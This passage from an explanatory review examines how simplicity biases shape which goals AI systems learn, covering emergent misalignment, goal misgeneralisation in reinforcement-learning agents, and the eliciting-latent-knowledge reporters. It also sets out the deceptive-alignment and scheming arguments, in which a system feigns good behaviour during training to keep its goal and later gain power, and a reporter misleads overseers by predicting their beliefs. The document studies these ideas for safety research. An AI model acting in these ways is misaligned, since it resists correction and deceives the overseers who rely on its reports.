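One possible answer is that the broad rule has a shorter description length. If a pretrained model already represents a harmful character, the broad rule needs only that concept, which took 20 bits in the earlier example. A rule that applies the character only to code needs another 20 bits for a second concept, to state the condition. The prior odds would then favour the broad rule by about a million to one. These numbers are illustrative, and Betley and colleagues did not measure the description length of either rule.

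The observed rates also don't fit a complete switch to the broad rule, since 80 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the eight questions were not misaligned. A mixture of rules would fit better, like the competing networks that Ahuja and colleagues found inside one model.

If pretraining determines which generalisation is simple for a model, different pretraining text might change which one it learns. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining text differed in its content about AI, including one with extra text about well-behaved AI systems. That model was less misaligned before fine-tuning, but all four became misaligned after training on any of three harmful datasets. If the description-length account is right, models probably learn the concept of a harmful character from text on many subjects, so changing only the text about AI has little effect on the concept's description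 length.

### Predicting the generalisation in advance

Betley and colleagues say that their first results surprised even researchers in the field, and they call for methods that can anticipate such effects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity on the test questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Activity from the version that had only been through pretraining also predicted this, which suggests that pretraining partly determines which questions will get misaligned answers.

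They also found that fine-tuning shifted the model's activity in similar ways on training and test questions, and that the shifts were more alike where the activity on the two sets overlapped more. This could help developers identify risky questions before they deploy a model, but it falls short of predicting which rule a model will learn from a new dataset.

Developers can also check for the effect during training, although researchers disagree about how much this helps. Betley and colleagues followed a 32-billion-weight model and concluded that stopping early would not be a simple remedy. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compares different training schedules and reports no strong run that was better aligned at the same or lower training loss. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that stopping early avoided the effect in most cases while keeping over 90 per cent of performance on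 the task. The last two results are compatible if the model learns the narrow task first and picks up the broader behaviour with the final improvements in fit. Stopping early would then avoid the broader behaviour but slightly reduce performance on the task.

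## Which goal a reinforcement-learning agent learns

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that depends on what happens. Training adjusts the agent's network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Designers choose the reward to match their intended goal, the one they want the trained agent to pursue. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns similar or higher reward in training but leads to different behaviour from the intended goal elsewhere, much as a shortcut does in a classifier.

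### Competence and goals

After a distribution shift, an agent may lose its skills and get stuck or wander. It may instead keep its skills and use them to pursue a proxy goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both failures in one agent. (This is not the Shah group that tested banded features.) The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

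When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. Because it was so good at following, it scored far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its own past rewards.

The reward was correct throughout, but the agent scored badly on the same reward it was trained to earn. Goal misgeneralisation therefore differs from cases where designers specify the wrong reward and the agent scores highly by doing something they didn't want.

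Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offer a formal test for telling a misdirected agent from an incompetent one. It compares two explanations of the path an agent takes. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other is that it is a "device" with fixed responses to what it observes:

P(path | agent) = sum over goals of P(goal) × P(path | goal)

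P(path | device) = sum over devices of P(device) × P(path | device)

An agent has misgeneralised if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the goal-directed explanation. On a 20-by-20 grid, a policy that walked directly to the goal's old position passed this test easily, because its path was about eight million times as probable under that explanation as under the alternative. Another policy, which moved at random until it crossed a memorised route, had only a 7 per cent probability of being goal-directed according to the test. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, and sensible prior weights for the goals are hard to choose.

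Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little more training. In both definitions, a goal describes the agent's behaviour, and the agent needn't represent it internally.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. They adapted games from Procgen, which generates new levels automatically, and trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. With so many levels, an agent has to learn skills that also work in levels it has never seen, because it can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

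In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training. When researchers then put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Moving right had earned just as much reward in training as going for the coin.

Some agents still touched the coin because it was in their way. To allow for this, the researchers worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident. The trained agent hit the coin slightly more often than that, so it may not have ignored the coin completely. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, the agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

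Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. In the replication, placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find coins anywhere in the level.

In the maze experiment, the agent was a mouse trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. It still went to that corner when the researchers moved the cheese. In a second version, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the agent could not rely on location. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so it generalised by colour more than by shape.

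In the keys-and-chests task, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting them was a good policy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying.

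Langosco and colleagues give two reasons why a proxy may be easier to learn than the intended goal. The proxy may depend on simpler features, or the agent may achieve it more often and so get more frequent feedback. The second reason applies to the keys, which the agent picks up on the way to every reward. How often an agent achieves a goal has little to do with the goal's description length, so an agent that favours easily learned goals won't always favour simple ones.

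### An agent that changed its goal

An agent that keeps learning can replace one goal with another. Shah and colleagues placed an agent in a small grid world and rewarded it for chopping down trees. New trees grew faster when more were standing, and very slowly when none were left, so the best policy was to chop less when trees were scarce. The agent learned continuously, without resets.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. At this stage, any improvement in chopping earned more reward, and the agent's experience was consistent with both chopping as fast as possible and chopping sustainably. As it became more skilled, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time.

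The agent then stopped seeking out trees when only one to three remained, which let them grow back. By the end, it largely left trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped readily when there were seven or more. The worlds then usually had six to nine trees.

This looks like a move from a simple goal to a more complex one, since the final policy needs a condition that the earlier one doesn't. But Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals between sustainable and indiscriminate chopping, and they did not measure how complex each was. The complexity of the final goal did not prevent the agent from learning it once the simpler one stopped earning reward.

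The agent could correct itself because succeeding at its first goal produced evidence against that goal. But that evidence can come too late. With the minimum growth rate set to zero, the agent still drove the trees to extinction, and they could not grow back whatever it learned afterwards.

### Do agents learn the simplest goal that fits?

Two parts of the same CoinRun agent learned different proxies, although they shared most of a network and trained on the same levels. The data and the architecture therefore did not lead to one simplest goal for the whole agent. The actor, which chooses actions, learned to move right. This seems to support the view that an agent learns the simplest goal that fits its training, because moving right needs no concept of a coin. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall at the end of the level, and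 a visible coin made no clear difference. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through that wall. In all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, the agent went through and kept going right, past the point where the critic's estimates were highest.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied another of these agents in detail in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, the cheese could be on any free square in a 5-by-5 region at the top right of the maze. They tested the agent with the cheese outside that region, and analysed 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged.

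The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. In the rest, it went to the corner or reached neither. Predictions of whether it would reach the cheese were 82.4 per cent accurate when based on three distances, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting that it would. The three were the distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the fork to the cheese both in a straight line and along the path. Even after allowing for the length of the path, the agent was more likely to reach cheese that was close to the fork in a straight line.

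The network also contained signals related to both goals. In a layer about halfway through, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the agent towards a place the researchers had chosen. Subtracting the pattern of activity that cheese normally produced made the agent much less likely to go towards the cheese. Adding another pattern made it more likely to go towards the corner, and both changes worked when applied together. Moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's position.

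This agent settled on a goal that looks more complicated than it needed to be. It did something close to "head for the top right, but go to the cheese if it looks near", which fits the training mazes, although the shorter "go to the cheese" fits every one of them too. "Go to the corner" is also short but fits less well, since the cheese was often a few squares from the corner. The agent's policy could plausibly still be the easiest for this kind of network, which builds up its view of a maze from small patches. But that claim depends on a measure of simplicity suited to the network, and Mini and colleagues did not estimate one.

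An agent may also learn a goal somewhere between two candidates. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, but not at every opportunity. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the world without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

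### Giving up reward for an easier goal

Evidence suggests that simplicity affects which goal an agent learns even when two policies earn different rewards. If it mattered only when rewards were equal, a few training levels that reward the intended goal and not the proxy would remove the proxy, given enough training. But when Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around the corner, the agent kept using location until the region was quite large, even though location had become an unreliable guide.

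Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three grid worlds and varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal required different behaviour, from none to one in ten. For comparison, they also trained some agents only on such levels. The table shows roughly what share ordinary training needed before agents pursued the intended goal.

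| Task | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach cheese that is usually in the top left corner | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Reach cheese that is usually on a dish | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Open chests, which usually outnumber keys | Collect keys | 10% |

In the first task, an agent that always goes to the corner misses the reward in nearly all the levels where the cheese is elsewhere. If those levels make up 5 per cent of training, it gives up about 5 per cent of the available reward. An inductive bias that only chose between goals earning equal reward could not explain why an agent learns to do this. The bias acts more like regularisation, trading some reward for simplicity.

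The compression formula for classifiers suggests that, with enough training, an agent should learn the better-fitting goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for much longer in the dish task, but this helped only slightly. Unlike a classifier, an agent influences its own training data. An agent that heads straight for the corner rarely finds cheese anywhere else, so it gets few of the rewards that would teach it to look. The results therefore don't show how much of the failure comes from a preference for simple goals and how much from a lack of useful experience.

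### What 298 agents preferred

Most of these experiments compare two goals that the researchers chose. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) instead measured agents' preferences over many objects and asked whether the agents' training history could predict those preferences.

Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in random mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. With three colours and four shapes, there were 12 possible training objects. They first trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps, then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 for the main analysis.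 They trained another 190 agents with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, for a total of 298.

Brown and Young tested each agent by putting two objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They added one new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

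Brown and Young first checked whether each agent's choices were consistent. They gave each object a score like those used to rank chess players, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. No set of scores could describe circular preferences, such as a cross over a ring, a ring over a diamond and a diamond over a cross. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict which object it would choose more often in each remaining pair. Leaving out pairs that were nearly tied, the predictions were right 89.7 per cent of the time. Nothing in training had required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects.

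Shape generally influenced choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But the pattern depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross preferred other crosses to other red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects. This may help explain why Langosco and colleagues' agent chose by colour between a yellow gem and a red line.

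These results are evidence against the simplest version of the simplicity claim, that agents learn the goal with the shortest description. For agents trained with one object in the maze, "go to whatever object is there" always earned the reward, and it can be described without mentioning colour or shape. Yet these agents did not pursue most other objects. It is also unclear why a cross would be simpler than a ring in general. The study shows that some features affect generalisation more than others, but not that description length is the reason.

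### How early goals persist

Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. Across the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first object scored much higher than in comparable agents never trained on that feature.

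When the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross became more attracted to red, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation, in which an easily learned feature slows the learning of others. Reversing the order of two objects that shared a feature could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

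Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that has ten adjustable numbers, one for each colour and shape, although the agents' networks have 4.8 million weights. These numbers form a vector w. An object's features form a vector φ, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the others. The object's value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw.

The matrix S controls how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. In the model, an agent that can reach either the object or nothing reaches the object with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

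The model simulates training by adjusting w to increase this probability, with a term that keeps it below 1. With only one object in the maze, the adjustment ends when v reaches a fixed target, 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ of 0.698 gives a target of about 1.43, so the agent reaches its training object about 81 per cent of the time.

Many settings of w give the training object exactly the target value. These settings form a flat surface, or a line if w has only two numbers. Training projects w onto that surface, meaning it moves w there by the shortest route. A second stage of training starts where the first ended and projects w onto the surface for the new object.

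Suppose an agent starts with weights w = (0, 0), where the value of red is w₁ and the value of a cross is 2w₂. The factor of 2 makes the agent learn about crosses more readily. Training on a red cross with a target of 1 requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. The point on this line nearest the starting weights is (0.2, 0.4), which gives red a value of 0.2 and a cross a value of 0.8. The agent would therefore prefer a blue cross to a red diamond.

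Training can also include a stage on a red patch with no recognisable shape, which requires w₁ = 1. If this stage comes second, w moves from (0.2, 0.4) to (1, 0.4). The agent learns to value red fully and keeps the value it had given to crosses. If it comes first, w moves to (1, 0). The red cross then already has a value of 1 because it is red, so the second stage changes nothing and the agent never learns to value crosses.

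| Training | Value of red | Value of a cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Red cross, then red patch | 1 | 0.8 |
| Red patch, then red cross | 1 | 0 |

The example exaggerates the effect, because the real objects always had a shape and the agents did learn something from the second stage. But the same calculation produces all three of Brown and Young's main findings: some features matter more than others, early values persist, and an existing value can prevent a new one from forming.

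### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 constants to all 298 agents. From an agent's training history alone, the model correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 87.7 per cent of pairs that weren't nearly tied. When they looked only at episodes in which the agent reached an object, the figure was 79.0 per cent. That figure is probably the fairer one to compare with the 89.7 per cent from scores fitted to each agent's own choices.

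Both figures are for the data used to fit the constants, but the model also worked on new cases. Its average error hardly changed when Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents far better than assuming every outcome was equally likely.

Early training matters, because a version of the model that considered only the last stage was right in 77.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 87.7 per cent for the full model. A version that treated both stages as simultaneous was right in 87.1 per cent, so the order of the stages explained little of the total variation, although it had a large effect in some cases.

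The experiment covers one network architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. The preference for shapes may be specific to convolutional networks, which often classify images by shape. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so chance may have affected individual results, although the large number of similar agents partly makes up for this. In the model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit a goal such as "chop trees only when there are plenty".

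### Training on the levels an agent handles worst

Inductive biases matter less if training includes enough levels where the proxy fails. But designers may not know what the proxy is, so they can't always add those levels by hand. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose finding them by looking for high regret, the difference between the most reward any policy could earn in a level and what the agent's policy earns there. An agent that ignores cheese outside the corner has high regret in exactly the levels that would train it to look for cheese.

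Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training instead minimises the agent's largest regret. An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on them.

The first theorem shows that ordinary training can allow misgeneralisation. Suppose total reward in a level ranges from 0 to 1, and training finds some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. Let α be the share of training levels in which some policy that is best for the proxy is not best for the intended goal. If α is no greater than ε, at least one policy that training could find pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment.

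The theorem also shows that this policy's average reward is more than β × C below the best possible, where β is the share of deployment levels in which some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the most reward available.

For example, suppose 1 per cent of training levels separate the goals and ε is 0.02. An agent that earns nothing in those levels and does perfectly in the others loses only 0.01 on average, which is within the training tolerance ε. If every level after deployment separates the goals, the agent may earn nothing. The theorem shows only that such a policy is possible. Whether training produces it depends on the inductive biases, which the theorem does not cover.

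The second theorem shows that minimax-regret training excludes this policy. The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. A single policy could then act perfectly in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mix of levels. In the example, the agent could lose at most 0.02 after deployment, no matter which proxy goals exist or how simple they are.

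This guarantee holds only if the adversary can generate the kinds of level the agent will meet after deployment, including those that separate the goals. Nobody has to identify those levels in advance, but the reward must be correct in them. If the levels the adversary finds are slightly less bad than the worst, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the gap. If the agent can't see everything about a level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the limit has to allow for it.

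Training on the levels with the lowest reward would be simpler, but it can fail when some levels offer little reward to any policy. In a maze where walls block the cheese, every policy earns nothing. An adversary that minimises reward could keep choosing that maze, although the agent would learn nothing from it. An adversary that maximises regret would choose another level, because the regret in that maze is zero.

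### Results in the grid worlds

Practical methods only approximate this contest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two. One stores the levels where the agent's regret seems highest and trains on them repeatedly. The other also makes random changes to those levels to produce similar ones. To estimate regret, both methods need the maximum reward possible in a level. The researchers used either the highest reward the agent had ever earned there or the exact maximum, calculated by a program that solved the level.

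In the task with cheese in the corner, both methods taught agents to go to the cheese when only 1 per cent of training levels separated the goals, while ordinary training failed at that share. With exact regret, the method that alters levels worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. It worked by training on the rare levels far more often than they appeared in the original mix.

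Neither method could help if no training level separated the goals and the allowed changes to levels couldn't create one that did. When the researchers allowed changes that could create such a level, the second method sometimes prevented misgeneralisation, even if none of the original levels separated the goals. As with background swapping for the bird images, the designers had to make it possible to generate the missing cases, but here they didn't need to specify which feature the agent should ignore.

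Estimating regret was the main practical weakness. In the keys-and-chests task, the method that alters levels did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from the agent's own best results. Test levels in this task have few chests, so an agent rarely earns the maximum by chance. The method then underestimates the available reward, so the levels that would correct the agent appear to have low regret.

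## Whether simplicity favours the intended goal or a proxy in advanced systems

Researchers could state the goals in the coin and cheese experiments exactly. Designers of more advanced systems often want things that are harder to define, such as honest answers. They train the system on people's judgements, which are sometimes wrong. A proxy goal may then be simpler than the intended one, or it may be more complex but match the flawed reward better. The table shows which rule a learner would settle on if it minimised total description length.

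| | Proxy is simpler | Proxy is more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule fits the training data better | Proxy at first, then intended rule | Intended rule |
| Both fit equally well | Proxy | Intended rule |
| Proxy fits better | Proxy | Intended rule at first, then proxy |

In cases where the learner switches, the compression formula for shortcuts gives the amount of data it needs to do so. Much of the disagreement about advanced systems is about which of these six cases applies.

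### Why a proxy might be simpler

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers trained networks that plan, meaning they search for actions that score well on some internal objective. Training selects a network for how it behaves, so training doesn't set this objective directly. The objective may match the reward everywhere, or only in the situations that came up in training.

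They argue that far more objectives match the reward in training alone than match it everywhere, so the larger group is more likely to include a very short one. Suppose one objective in 1,000 takes fewer than 50 bits to describe. If ten objectives match the reward everywhere, the chance that any of them is that short is about 1 per cent. If 10,000 match it only in training, at least one of them almost certainly is. This calculation assumes that objectives matching the reward everywhere are no more likely to be short than the others, which is doubtful when the reward itself is simple. In the cheese maze, for example, "go to the cheese" is about as short as any proxy.

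A goal also takes more bits to specify if a system can't learn about it from its inputs. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but left them caring about things like food and pain. Early humans could sense food and pain directly, but they had no evidence that DNA existed. To care about their genes, they would have needed an inborn model of DNA, which would have required a much longer description.

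Proxies can also save computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip that reasoning. Designers might penalise long computations to discourage networks from planning, but Hubinger and colleagues warn that if a planning network appears anyway, the penalty makes it more likely to pursue a proxy.

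To remove the proxies, they suggest training on a very wide range of situations, so that every objective simpler than the reward fails in at least one of them. They expect this to get exponentially harder as the reward gets more complex. The number of simpler objectives does grow exponentially, since there are about 2¹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 100 bits, but the number of situations needed may not. If each situation ruled out half of the remaining objectives, about 100 situations would be enough. The proxies that are difficult to remove are those that differ from the reward only in rare situations that nobody thinks to include.

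Hubinger and colleagues call their work speculative. They also judge a network against the reward, so one that matched a flawed reward everywhere would count as a success in their terms without pursuing the intended goal.

### Reporting the truth or predicting what people believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) suggests that the proxy may be simpler or more complex than the intended rule, depending on the system. It imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the system chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera and still produce a video that looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering.

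The designers therefore train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two quite different reporters would do well on these cases. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human concepts and answers from that. The human simulator answers as a person watching the video would. The two agree whenever people are right. When a plan fools people into believing that a stolen diamond is still in the room, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

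The direct translator is the intended rule, and it may well be the simpler one. It needs only a way to find each human concept in the predictor's internal state, whereas the human simulator needs a model of how people reason. But the translator can get longer as the predictor's concepts become less like human ones, while the model of human reasoning stays the same length. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents the world as atoms or fields, and a reporter that has to say from that representation how many people are in a room.

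They make this more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. People in this world see only how many cells are on in each large block, and they think in terms of a few kinds of moving object. The predictor tracks every cell. A translator stores the pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, while a human simulator stores only how people expect the objects to behave. Suppose there are five kinds of object and people's expectations take 10,000 bits to describe. If each pattern fills a square of 20 by 20 cells and can't be compressed, the five patterns take 2,000 bits and the translator is simpler. With squares of 100 by 100 cells, they take 50,000 bits and the human simulator is simpler.

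Pretraining could also make the human simulator simpler. A predictor that has learned about scenes with people in them probably has a model of how people reason, and a reporter that reuses this model needs very few extra bits to implement the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues think such reuse is almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter are trained together. Pretraining can therefore make a proxy simpler, as well as an intended rule, by supplying the concepts it uses.

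### Mistakes in the labels

If people sometimes give confident but wrong answers, the human simulator fits the training data better than the direct translator because it predicts their mistakes. Suppose the direct translator takes 100 bits to describe and disagrees with 2 per cent of the labels, while the human simulator takes 400 bits and matches them all. Listing the translator's exceptions takes about 0.141 bits per label, so its total description length for N labels is about 100 + 0.141N bits, which reaches 400 at about 2,100 labels. Simplicity bias therefore favours the intended rule below that number and the proxy above it.

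| Share of labels with a predictable mistake | Examples at which the proxy takes over | Mistakes among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | About 2,100 | 42 |
| 0.2% | About 14,400 | 29 |
| 0.01% | About 204,000 | 20 |
| None | Never | 0 |

More careful labelling delays the switch away from the intended rule, but it changes the number of mistakes at the switch much less than the number of examples. A 300-bit advantage for the intended rule offsets a few dozen predictable mistakes, so collecting more labels of the same quality eventually produces enough mistakes to outweigh it. Careless slips matter less because, if no rule can predict them, they add the same number of bits for both reporters.

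The figures are invented, and real networks only roughly minimise description length. But Christiano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a formula. They expect that if training favoured the honest reporter when the labels were perfect, it would still do so if the labels contained few enough mistakes. They also point out that if training a reporter takes only 10,000 examples, designers can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000, because the training set would then probably contain no mistakes.

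Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce mistakes in the data. Trainers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and an AI critic could point out how that person might be wrong. Designers could also look for the few examples that most influence how the reporter answers difficult questions, then check or remove them. Christiano and colleagues consider these mistakes a smaller obstacle than the choice between two reporters that fit perfect data equally well.

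### Attempts to penalise the human simulator

Since complexity could favour either reporter, Christiano and colleagues looked for other penalties that would favour the honest one, the translator. A penalty on computation is promising because the human simulator has to reason through a person's whole view of the scene to answer even one question. The translator can use what the predictor has already worked out, and larger predictors work out more. But if the training questions are easy enough, the simulator can answer them with a fixed amount of computation, while finding the answer in an enormous predictor may take more. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a harder set of questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

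Another penalty applies to reporters that rely on late steps in the predictor's calculation. The predictor normally works out that a robber has taken the diamond before it works out what the camera will show, so the honest answer should be available earlier. But suppose the robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond. People will then believe the diamond is safe whether or not the theft happens. A reporter that stopped as soon as it could tell what people would believe would answer "safe" before the predictor had worked out whether there would be a theft.

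Researchers also considered rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could earn this reward without revealing any more of what the predictor had worked out. The reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person watching the video would consider possible.

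These counterexamples show that a training method could fail, but not how likely failure is. Christiano and colleagues looked for methods that work in every case they could imagine, including unlikely ones. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

### Behaving well for the sake of another goal

The proxies discussed so far have to lead to rewarded behaviour fairly directly. A system that understood its own training might behave well whatever its goal, to avoid being changed. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and illustrate it with a robot on a small grid. The reward is for reaching corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B as many times as possible in five episodes. Training can change the robot only after each of the first two episodes. If it goes to B in either of them, training makes A its goal, and it reaches B only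 once. If it goes to A in both, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three.

Deceptive alignment requires a goal that extends beyond the next change to the network, some understanding of what training rewards, and an expectation that training will eventually stop or lose its power to change the system. A system that meets these conditions doesn't need a goal that resembles the intended one. Its goal could be very short, because it could infer from its surroundings what its designers want instead of storing a full description. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think that selection for short descriptions might favour deceptive alignment.

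In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a system a schemer if it does well in training in order to gain power later for itself or other AIs. He estimates a probability of about 25 per cent that a goal-directed system would be scheming if it were somewhat more capable than people, understood its situation and had gone through standard training on varied, long tasks.

Carlsmith gives a strict and a hazy version of the counting argument. In the strict version, a schemer could do well in training with any of a wide range of goals, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific one, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. The hazy version is only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason training wouldn't select one. He finds the hazy version more convincing.

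According to the simplicity argument, such a wide range of goals also probably includes some very simple ones, which training would favour. Carlsmith thinks this is probably true in some sense but gives it little weight beyond the counting argument. He mainly doubts that the effect is large. Schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so a schemer's only advantage in simplicity comes from using one concept instead of another as its goal. He guesses that this advantage is substantially smaller than the disadvantage of the extra reasoning a schemer has to do.

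He also doubts that scheming would work reliably. Training might keep changing the system's goals even while it behaved well, and the system might never gain enough power to advance the surviving goals and make scheming worthwhile. Before a system understands its situation, training also penalises any goal that leads it to give up reward.

### How many bits a simpler goal could save

In the earlier example of a pretrained model, naming one of its million or so concepts took about 20 bits. A schemer that could use almost any concept as its goal would save at most that much. By comparison, a model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes 1.6 trillion bits to write out.

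The saving can matter even though it is tiny compared with the model. For a Bayesian learner with a prior based on description length, 20 bits change the odds by a factor of about a million, however long the rest of the description is. But the saving can decide the outcome only if the other differences between the two systems add up to less than 20 bits. If the extra reasoning for scheming took 10 bits to describe, the schemer would be favoured by about 1,000 to 1, whereas at 30 bits the non-schemer would be favoured by the same factor.

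The extra reasoning may also make the schemer slightly worse at its tasks. If the performance loss is equivalent to 0.001 bits per training example, it cancels a 20-bit saving on the goal after 20,000 examples. Hubinger and colleagues note that on complex tasks, looking for opportunities to stop cooperating might take very little computation compared with the task itself. But even a small loss can outweigh the saving over a long training run, because the loss recurs with every example and the saving counts only once.

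Designers may be able to increase this disadvantage. Carlsmith suggests putting systems under more time pressure, making them reason in text that people can read, and making real opportunities to escape harder to distinguish from traps. But penalising computation might also encourage the other kind of proxy, which a system pursues because it is quicker to work out than the intended goal.

### The overfitting comparison

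Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise, because far more of the functions that fit the training data fail on new cases than succeed. In one experiment they cite, a network was trained to add four-digit numbers using only 992 problems, out of 100 million possible pairs of numbers. There are 19,999 possible answers, so almost every function that fits those problems gets most other sums wrong, yet the network learned to solve new ones.

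Networks can also represent functions that generalise badly. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do badly on held-out data. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Their weights were usually close to those of networks that generalised well, so ordinary training reaches good solutions even though bad ones are nearby.

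Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when there is no known reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how someone divides up the outcomes. For example, if a falling die were equally likely to come to rest in any orientation, dice would often end up on a corner.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) includes in its general form of the argument the condition that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. A neural network's inductive bias can be such a reason, so Belrose and Pope are right that the strict version fails if it gives equal weight to every goal or function. The experiments with random weights described earlier support them, because they show that networks are far more likely to compute some functions than others even before training.

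### Counting programs instead of functions

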